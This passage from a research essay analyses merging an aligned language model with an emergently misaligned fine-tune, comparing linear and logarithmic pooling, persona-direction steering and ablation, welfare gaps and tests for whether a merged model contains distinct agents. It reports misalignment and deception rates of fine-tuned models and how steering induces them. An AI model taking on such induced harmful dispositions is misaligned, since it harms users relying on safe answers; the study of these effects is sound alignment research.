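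Training on secure code caused much of the same instability, lowering repeatability by 60%. The size of the changes differed more clearly. When a secure-code model's repeated ratings disagreed, they spanned only one point on the six-point scale in 67% to 71% of cases. The insecure-code models' ratings spanned two or more points in 49% to 74% of cases of disagreement. These larger changes are closer to a switch between dispositions from one sample to the next, and they appeared even at a temperature of 0.1. A harmful endpoint can thus vary more both between prompts and between samples before anyone averages its weights with another model's.

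### Removing and adding a persona

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning brings out a persona, a character the model had already learned to imitate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a description of the writer as reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. The differences in internal activations gave up to four directions at each of three layers, which together form the "persona subspace".

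Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while removing these directions from its activations. The resulting model gave no misaligned responses to unrelated questions, compared with 27.7% after fine-tuning without the intervention and 27.5% when random directions were removed instead. The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad financial advice, so it may have removed the ability to portray any reckless character. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

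Adding the main persona direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment that grew with the strength of the addition.

| Strength | Misaligned responses | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 94.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 90.9 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 79.9 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 61.5 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 38.8 |

With a random direction, the average stayed near 95. The persona direction lowered it by about 4 points at a strength of 0.15, though almost no responses were misaligned, and by 15 points at 0.20. Misaligned responses explain about 5 of those 15 points, or at most 9 under a broader count that Nadaf describes. The other responses must therefore have become worse too, which would not happen if the model were only switching between a good character and a bad one.

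### A separate character or a gradual loss of alignment

If the model switched between two characters, the scores of its responses should cluster near the two ends of the scale. The scores in the table better fit a model whose recklessness varies by degrees. The best evidence for a distinct persona is that removing a few directions prevented misalignment on all of Nadaf's test questions, but those directions could instead control how reckless the model is.

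Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models do not switch wholesale to an evil persona. When they told models to act evil, harm had no consistent relationship with the prompt's distance from the training data, unlike in the fine-tuned models. This is limited evidence against switching, because a fine-tuned model could adopt the persona more often on prompts close to its training data. They also averaged harm over groups of prompts, so their results don't show whether a few responses were extremely harmful or all were mildly harmful.

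Costa and Vicente object more directly. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play toxic characters, but most of the insecure-code models, with no role to play, rated both highly. Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, possibly in addition to favouring a darker one. Domingues and colleagues' results also count against a single evil persona that varies only in strength. If there were one, fine-tunes with equal misalignment rates would tend to misbehave in the same ways.

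On balance, the evidence favours gradual internal changes over a character that is either present or absent. Such changes can still produce all-or-nothing behaviour, as the more extreme questionnaire answers show. Interpolating with one of these models could therefore change the answers to some questions gradually and others abruptly.

### Comparing the midpoint with both endpoints

Nadaf's fine-tuned model shows how an inherited pattern could mislead a tester. Its misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. If no question had a rate above one half, differences between questions would account for less than a third of the variance in harmful-or-safe labels. The rest would be variation between responses to the same question, although some of it could come from differences between the three training runs that Nadaf pooled.

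Suppose the harmful model misbehaves 48% of the time on one question and the aligned model 0.2% of the time. At α = 0.5, linear pooling gives a rate of 24% and logarithmic pooling gives 4%. On a question where both models misbehave 0.2% of the time, both rules give 0.2%. Under either rule, the midpoint model would misbehave at different rates on the two questions because the harmful model does.

The remedy is to test both endpoints on the same prompts, as with variation inherited from the aligned parent. In this invented example, each model gives 20 responses to every prompt, and the table shows how many are harmful.

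| Prompt | Aligned endpoint | Harmful endpoint | Midpoint | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | The endpoints agree, so the prompt reveals nothing about blending |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 | The midpoint behaves like the harmful endpoint |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | The midpoint behaves like the harmful endpoint, which already varied between samples |
| D | 0 | 20 | 10 | Interpolation has created a switch by sample |

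From the midpoint column alone, A and B look like a switch by prompt, and C and D look identical. A simple correction is to calculate how far the midpoint has moved from one endpoint's harm rate to the other's:

(midpoint rate − aligned rate) / (harmful rate − aligned rate)

This gives 1 for B and C, 0.5 for D and no value for A. Domingues and colleagues use a similar formula to measure the effect of fine-tuning, but with 100% in place of the harmful endpoint's rate. Subtracting the aligned rate matters because the models they tested had deception rates of 46% to 70% on their deception prompts even before fine-tuning. The same comparison works for average harm scores, but a tester still needs the spread of scores at all three points to recognise a graded pattern.

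The correction becomes unreliable when the endpoints' rates are close. A tester would need roughly 590 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the midpoint's harm rate is half the harmful endpoint's rate of 7.5%. Testers who keep only the prompts on which the harmful endpoint misbehaved should also sample that endpoint again on those prompts. It will have misbehaved on some of them by chance, so without new samples the midpoint will look safer by comparison than it is.

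Using prompts on which the harmful endpoint almost always misbehaves avoids most of these problems, but there may be few such prompts for an emergently misaligned model. A model fine-tuned directly on harmful requests would be a better endpoint for a first experiment on blending and switching.

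## What each pattern implies for reading a merged model as several agents

One way to describe a midpoint model is the composite-agent reading, which treats a single network as several agents whose preferences or policies are combined by a rule. Here the agents would be the aligned and the harmful parent. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have long studied such rules, and each pattern of behaviour resembles one of them. But different rules can produce the same pattern, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that the network contains two agents.

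### A rule for each pattern

In a switch by sample, each response could have come from a single parent. The matching rule is a linear pool over whole responses, which picks a parent at random and uses it to generate the whole response. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes it as drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting that voter's first choice. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, any scheme based on ranked ballots must be a lottery over dictators if it never rewards voters for misreporting their preferences and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another.

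Random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. Suppose one voter values a refusal at 10, a hedge at 9 and full compliance at 0, and another has the reverse preferences. An even lottery between the two voters gives each an expected value of 5. Hedging every time would give both 9, but neither ranks the hedge first, so the lottery never picks it.

The developer of one parent model could do something similar to misreporting by making that parent more extreme. Suppose the aligned parent refuses a prompt 99% of the time and the harmful one 3% of the time. Training the aligned parent to refuse 99.99% of the time would raise the midpoint's refusal rate from 64% to 95% under logarithmic pooling, but only from 51% to 51.5% under linear pooling.

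Logarithmic pooling is the natural match for the graded pattern because it favours responses that have at least moderate probability in both parents. In the earlier example of refusing, complying and hedging, it raised the probability of hedging from 10% in each parent to 62% at the midpoint.

A switch by prompt suggests a division of contexts, in which each parent controls some of the prompts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, treat dictatorship, where one member has all the weight, as the limiting case of both linear and logarithmic pooling. Under a division of contexts, the harmful parent's weight would jump between 0 and 1 from prompt to prompt. Dietrich and List warn that if members' weights vary from event to event, the pooled probabilities may not add up as probabilities must. Weights that vary between prompts avoid this problem, because each prompt has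 its own probability distribution.

### Why a pattern does not identify its rule

A logarithmic pool can also switch by prompt while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the aligned parent's refusal log-odds are 12 on one prompt and 6 on another, while the harmful parent's are −6 and −12. At α = 0.5 the averages are 3 and −3, so the midpoint model refuses the first prompt 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A linear pool would refuse each about half the time.

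The merged model follows the more confident parent on each prompt, although both parents have equal weight throughout. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the logarithmic pool as averaging the experts' evidence. On the first prompt, strong evidence for refusing outweighs weaker evidence for complying. A tester who looked only at the midpoint might conclude that the parents had divided the prompts between them. Testing the parents as well would show that their log-odds predict whether the merged model refuses each prompt, as well as switching points of 0.67 and 0.33.

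The other patterns are ambiguous too.

| Pattern | Rule it suggests | Another way to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch by sample | Linear pool over whole responses | Logarithmic pool, if the parents are about equally confident and share no compromise |
| Graded | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool, if both parents usually hedge |
| Switch by prompt | Division of contexts | Logarithmic pool, if the more confident parent differs between prompts |

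Logarithmic pooling can make behaviour common that is rare in both endpoints. Suppose the aligned model nearly always refuses, complies once in 100 million responses and writes broken text once in 10,000. The harmful model has the refusal and compliance rates swapped and writes the same broken text equally often. At α = 0.5, the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities is about 0.0001 for each outcome, so the pooled model produces each about a third of the time. Broken text from a merged model therefore does not rule out logarithmic pooling.

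Opinion pooling theory suggests better tests because it describes each pooling rule by the properties the rule preserves. Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace, and give the standard argument for it. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only rule that leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

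The second condition gives a test of the merged model's refusals. In the hedging example, the parents refuse with probabilities 0.900 and 0.001. Suppose further training makes the harmful parent nearly always comply where it used to hedge, but leaves its refusal rate at 0.001. The midpoint model still refuses 45% of the time under linear pooling, but under logarithmic pooling its refusal rate rises from 19% to 46%, because hedging, which used to be its most likely response, has almost disappeared.

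Pairs of features provide another test. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that two events that are independent for every member usually become dependent in a linear pool. Suppose the aligned model includes a warning in 90% of its responses and withholds key details in 90%, the harmful model does each in 10%, and the two features are independent within each model. Both pools then give each feature a rate of 50% at the midpoint, but they differ in how often the features occur together.

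| Response from the midpoint model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, details withheld | 41% | 25% |
| Warning, details given | 9% | 25% |
| No warning, details withheld | 9% | 25% |
| No warning, details given | 41% | 25% |

The correlation between the two features is 0.64 in the linear pool and 0 in the logarithmic one. A tester could measure it from repeated responses to one prompt. Dietrich and List caution that logarithmic pooling doesn't preserve independence in general, but it does in this example because the two features completely describe a response. Real responses have many more features, so the tester should also measure the correlation in each parent and check whether it is higher in the merged model.

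The main argument for logarithmic pooling is external Bayesianity: when new information arrives, the members get the same result whether they update their probabilities before or after pooling them. For a language model, the new information is the text written so far, so a logarithmic pool over whole responses can keep the same weights after any opening. A linear pool has to keep adjusting its weights, and a merged network has no explicit step for doing that. Strict random dictatorship is therefore an unlikely description of weight averaging, unless the parents agree on everything after the opening.

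Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pooling for people who share the same information and multiplicative pooling for people with separate information. If several experts each have private evidence that raises their estimate to 0.9, their combined evidence should support an estimate above 0.9. Something similar applies to merging. Suppose a model refuses half the time, and two fine-tunes of it, trained on different data, each refuse 90% of the time. If the logits are linear in the weights, averaging the fine-tunes gives a model that refuses 90% of the time, while adding both sets of weight changes to the original gives one that refuses 99% of the time. With an aligned model and its own harmful fine-tune, there is only one set of changes, and adding it to the aligned model gives the harmful model.

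### Whether the parents gain from the combination

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply opinion pooling to neural networks and ask when a combination benefits its members. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next token, and assume it favours the outcomes it makes likely. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because training usually adjusts a network to maximise the log-probability of its training text. The composite agent is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions.

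If agent i has the distribution Pᵢ and the composite has P, the agent's welfare gap is

gap = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The gap is the agent's average welfare when the composite chooses the outcomes, minus its average welfare when the agent chooses them itself. If the gap is positive, the agent benefits from joining the composite.

In the hedging example, the aligned parent's welfare, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), is −0.11 from a refusal, −2.31 from a hedge and −6.91 from full compliance. On its own, it refuses 90% of the time and has an average welfare of −0.33. Its average is −2.76 under the logarithmic pool, a welfare gap of about −2.4, and −3.39 under the linear pool, a gap of about −3.1. The harmful parent has the same averages and gaps because its preferences between refusing and complying are exactly reversed.

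Both parents lose under either rule, though less under the logarithmic one. No other rule could bring both close to breaking even. The hedge has the highest combined welfare of the three responses, at −4.63, compared with −0.66 when each parent acts alone. A model that always hedged would still leave each parent about 2.0 nats worse off than acting alone.

With only two outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that a logarithmic pool can never benefit one of two differing agents without harming the other. If xᵢ is an agent's chance of refusing and x is the pool's, the gap is

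(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ))

An agent gains only if the pool gives that agent's usual response, whether refusing or complying, more often than the agent does. The pool's refusal rate always lies between the two agents' rates, so both lose when one usually refuses and the other usually complies. In the example, the parents refuse the prompt 99% and 3% of the time and the pool refuses it 64% of the time, so the gaps are −1.6 for the aligned parent and −2.1 for the harmful one. If both agents usually refuse, or both usually comply, one gains and the other loses.

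Linear pooling can't benefit all its members however many outcomes there are. For two parents, a short calculation shows why. Write H for entropy, the average of −log P, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. The gaps are

aligned: α × [H(P₀) − H(P₁) − KL(P₁‖P₀)]

harmful: (1 − α) × [H(P₁) − H(P₀) − KL(P₀‖P₁)]

When the two brackets are added, the entropies cancel and leave only the two KL divergences with minus signs. The sum is negative whenever the parents differ, so at least one bracket must be negative. A parent can gain from the other's turns only if the other is more predictable, and this can't be true of both. Lee and colleagues explain this intuitively with random dictatorship, where choosing a dictator whose preferences strongly oppose the other members' can harm them a lot.

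With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit all its members because it can be more predictable than any of them. In Lee and colleagues' proof of this, all the agents strongly favour the same outcome and differ only in their less likely choices. Swapping two numbers in the hedging example gives a similar case, in which each parent hedges with probability 0.900, chooses its own extreme with probability 0.099, and still chooses the other extreme with probability 0.001.

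| | Each parent hedges 9.9% of the time | Each parent hedges 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint hedges, logarithmic pool | 62% | 98% |
| Each parent's gap, logarithmic pool | −2.4 | +0.13 |
| Each parent's gap, linear pool | −3.1 | −0.23 |

In the second column, both parents gain because the pool nearly always produces the response they both favour. If the chance of the opposite extreme stays at 0.001, they both gain once each hedges more than about 63% of the time. A model trained to help as much as is safe might hedge that often on some prompts. But a parent that hedges on most harmful requests isn't very harmful, so mutual gain is least likely for the pairs that disagree most.

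### Two kinds of geometric mean

In economics, Nash (1950) argued in *The Bargaining Problem* that two rational bargainers with opposed interests and equal skill would choose the option that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. In one example, Bill and Jack trade small possessions, and the best exchange gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. Maximising the product also maximises its square root, the geometric mean of the gains.

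Nash's bargaining solution and logarithmic pooling both use a geometric mean, but Nash's solution applies it to the utilities that the parties expect from the whole arrangement, while the pool applies it to the probabilities that the parents give to each response. In the framework of Lee and colleagues, utility is log-probability, so a geometric mean of probabilities corresponds to an arithmetic mean of utilities. The pool is thus closer to adding up everyone's welfare than to bargaining. It converts the average utilities into probabilities with softmax instead of always picking the option with the highest total, which is why it hedges 62% of the time rather than every time.

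Nash's solution applies only if both parties can gain, so it depends on what happens without a deal. If each parent would otherwise run as a separate model, the hedging example has no bargain, since no arrangement benefits both. If the alternative is instead broken text to which each parent gives a probability of one in a million, all three responses are improvements for both parents, and Nash's solution is to hedge every time. Averaging weights does not determine which alternative is the right one.

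Bargaining can also lead to a switch by sample. Nash notes that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who gains. If each party values its favourite response at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a hedge at 0.4, with no deal worth 0, then an even lottery between the two favourites gives each an expected value of 0.5, which is better than the hedge. If both value the hedge at 0.7, they should always hedge, which would produce the graded pattern.

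Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise the geometric average of some natural quantity. One of these is Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later restatement, also derives Thompson sampling from this principle. Applied to two agents, the principle can lead straight to random dictatorship. Suppose each agent cares only about the chance that the composite picks its favourite response, and the harmful agent has weight α. If r is the chance of refusing, the weighted geometric average of the two chances is

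r^(1 − α) × (1 − r)^α

This is largest at r = 1 − α, so the composite should refuse with a probability equal to the aligned agent's weight.

The table compares the results for the hedging example at α = 0.5.

| Rule | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool: arithmetic mean of probabilities | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool: geometric mean of probabilities | 19% | 62% | 19% |
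| Nash bargaining, with broken text if there is no deal | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of each agent's chance of getting its favourite | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last three rules all use geometric means, yet their results range from always hedging to never hedging. If averaging weights approximately averages logits, this supports the second row but gives no reason to think that the merged model follows either of the last two rules.

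### Many decompositions of one model

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different components. In the hedging example, the midpoint model is a logarithmic pool of the aligned and harmful parents. But it is just as much a pool of one agent that picks all three responses at random and another that hedges 84% of the time, neither of which resembles an aligned or a harmful model. Finding that some pair of agents reproduces a model's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the model consists of those agents.

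This is a strong objection to dividing an ordinary network into agents after the fact. It is weaker for a merged model, because the experimenter knows both parents and the mixing weight in advance and has nothing left to adjust. Averaging the parents' logits with that weight gives one predicted distribution for each prompt and position in the text, which the experimenter can compare with the merged model's actual distribution.

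To run this test, an experimenter would sample responses from the merged model and feed each partial response to all three models. At every token, they would compare the merged model's probabilities with those from the parents' averaged logits and those from the linear pool. Only tokens on which the parents disagree should count, because the two rules make the same prediction elsewhere.

A suitable control would replace the harmful parent with another harmful fine-tune of the same aligned model. If the substitute's logits predicted the merged model just as well, the match would show only that the merged model had become generally more harmful. Kiss and colleagues used an unrelated third model for a similar purpose in their image-classifier experiment.

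If the prediction failed, the experimenter could check whether a different mixing weight fit the results. Suppose the midpoint model behaved on every prompt like a logarithmic pool that gave the harmful agent a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Reading the model as several agents would still be useful, because that one corrected weight would predict its behaviour on new prompts. If every prompt needed its own weight, the reading would only redescribe the results. Interactions between components of the network could make the weight vary in this way.

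The evidence so far allows either outcome, since Zhou and colleagues' results make averaged logits plausible but Kiss and colleagues' results count against them.

### One policy that depends on the prompt

A merged model might refuse half of all harmful requests because it has a single policy of refusing the more serious ones. Ordinary aligned models also help with some requests and refuse others, and nobody concludes that they contain a helpful agent and a cautious one. A model also doesn't need two agents to refuse a prompt in one sample and comply with it in another. The unmerged aligned models that Larsen tested gave both refusals and full compliance to some prompts.

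Averaging can also produce what looks like a negotiated settlement without any negotiation. Two housemates who prefer 18 and 22 degrees might bargain their way to 20. Averaging the settings of two thermostats, at 18 and 22, also gives one thermostat set to 20, but that thermostat doesn't contain two agents.

Behaviour alone can't settle whether a merged model is several agents or one, because every pooled distribution is also a single distribution. Both descriptions can be true, but they can differ in how well they predict new behaviour. If the pooled logits are accurate, an experimenter can use the parents to predict the merged model's response probabilities for untested prompts and mixing weights. To make the same predictions, a single-policy description such as "it complies with requests below a certain level of seriousness" would need a measure of seriousness and a threshold for each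 mixing weight.

A fair comparison would fit the single-policy description on half of the prompts, then test both descriptions on the other half. If the single-policy description did as well as the pooled logits, it would be the better one, since it doesn't require running two extra networks. Prompts that differ in seriousness but not in the parents' log-odds would be especially informative, because the pooled logits predict the same refusal rate for all of them, while the single policy predicts more refusals for the more serious ones.

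Even if the pooled logits clearly gave the best predictions, this would support the two-parent description only as a summary of the merged model's behaviour. It would show that the parents' probabilities are the right inputs for predicting that behaviour, but not that two agents compete inside the network.

### Whether log-probability measures what an agent wants

The welfare gaps depend on treating log-probability as utility. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing to how networks are trained, but pre-training rewards a model for predicting existing text, not for bringing about text it considers likely. Later training often adds other goals, such as producing responses that people prefer or answers that a program can check.

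Log-probability is also a strange measure of welfare, because it rates an agent's welfare highest when the composite always produces the agent's single most likely response. By this measure, a model that can write thousands of different poems would be best off writing the same one every time.

A model that misbehaves less than half the time gives another odd result. In the earlier example, the harmful model misbehaves 48% of the time on one question, the aligned model does so 0.2% of the time, and their logarithmic pool does so about 4% of the time. The harmful model's gap is then +0.04 nats and the aligned model's is −0.24 nats. The harmful model seems to benefit from becoming much safer because it already behaved well slightly more than half the time.

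The theorems do not always hold under other measures of welfare. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which each of two agents usually produces one outcome but values the other. Pooling makes the two outcomes equally likely, so both agents gain even though there are only two outcomes. These agents habitually act against their own preferences, as some people do. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on assuming that agents want whatever they are most likely to do.

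A more modest interpretation avoids these problems by treating the welfare gap as a useful measure of how far the merged model has moved from each parent, without assuming that either parent wants anything. E_P[log Pᵢ] is the average log-probability that parent i assigns to the merged model's responses, and a tester can estimate it by running those responses through the parent. In the hedging example, the pool's responses have a perplexity of about 16 under each parent, compared with 1.4 for the parent's own responses.

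### What the averaged weights contain

Unlike an ensemble, a merged network has only one set of weights, and nobody could recover the parents from it without further information. A merged weight of 0.23 might be the average of 0.20 and 0.26, or of 0.10 and 0.36. In the earlier toy example, the averaged network always returns zero, so it retains none of the parents' abilities.

Lee and colleagues accept that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network. Their results constrain how components combine if they exist at the level of probabilities. This protects the theory from the objection, but also means that confirming the pooled-logit prediction would not locate either parent inside the merged model. Zhou and colleagues' results are at least as consistent with a network that computes one set of blended features at each layer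 as with one that runs two separate computations.

A stronger version of the composite-agent reading would have to predict the effects of editing the network. If the harmful parent survived as a distinct part of the merged model, removing that part should restore the aligned parent's behaviour, including on prompts not used to find the part. The experimenter would have to find it without using the difference between the parents' weights, because subtracting the harmful model's share of that difference restores the aligned model whether or not a distinct harmful part exists.

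If removing a small set of directions from a merged model eliminated nearly all of its harmful responses and left its other abilities intact, we would have much better reason to speak of a harmful component inside the network. Nadaf came close to this kind of test by removing persona directions from an already misaligned model, but that model was fine-tuned rather than merged, and most of its misalignment remained.
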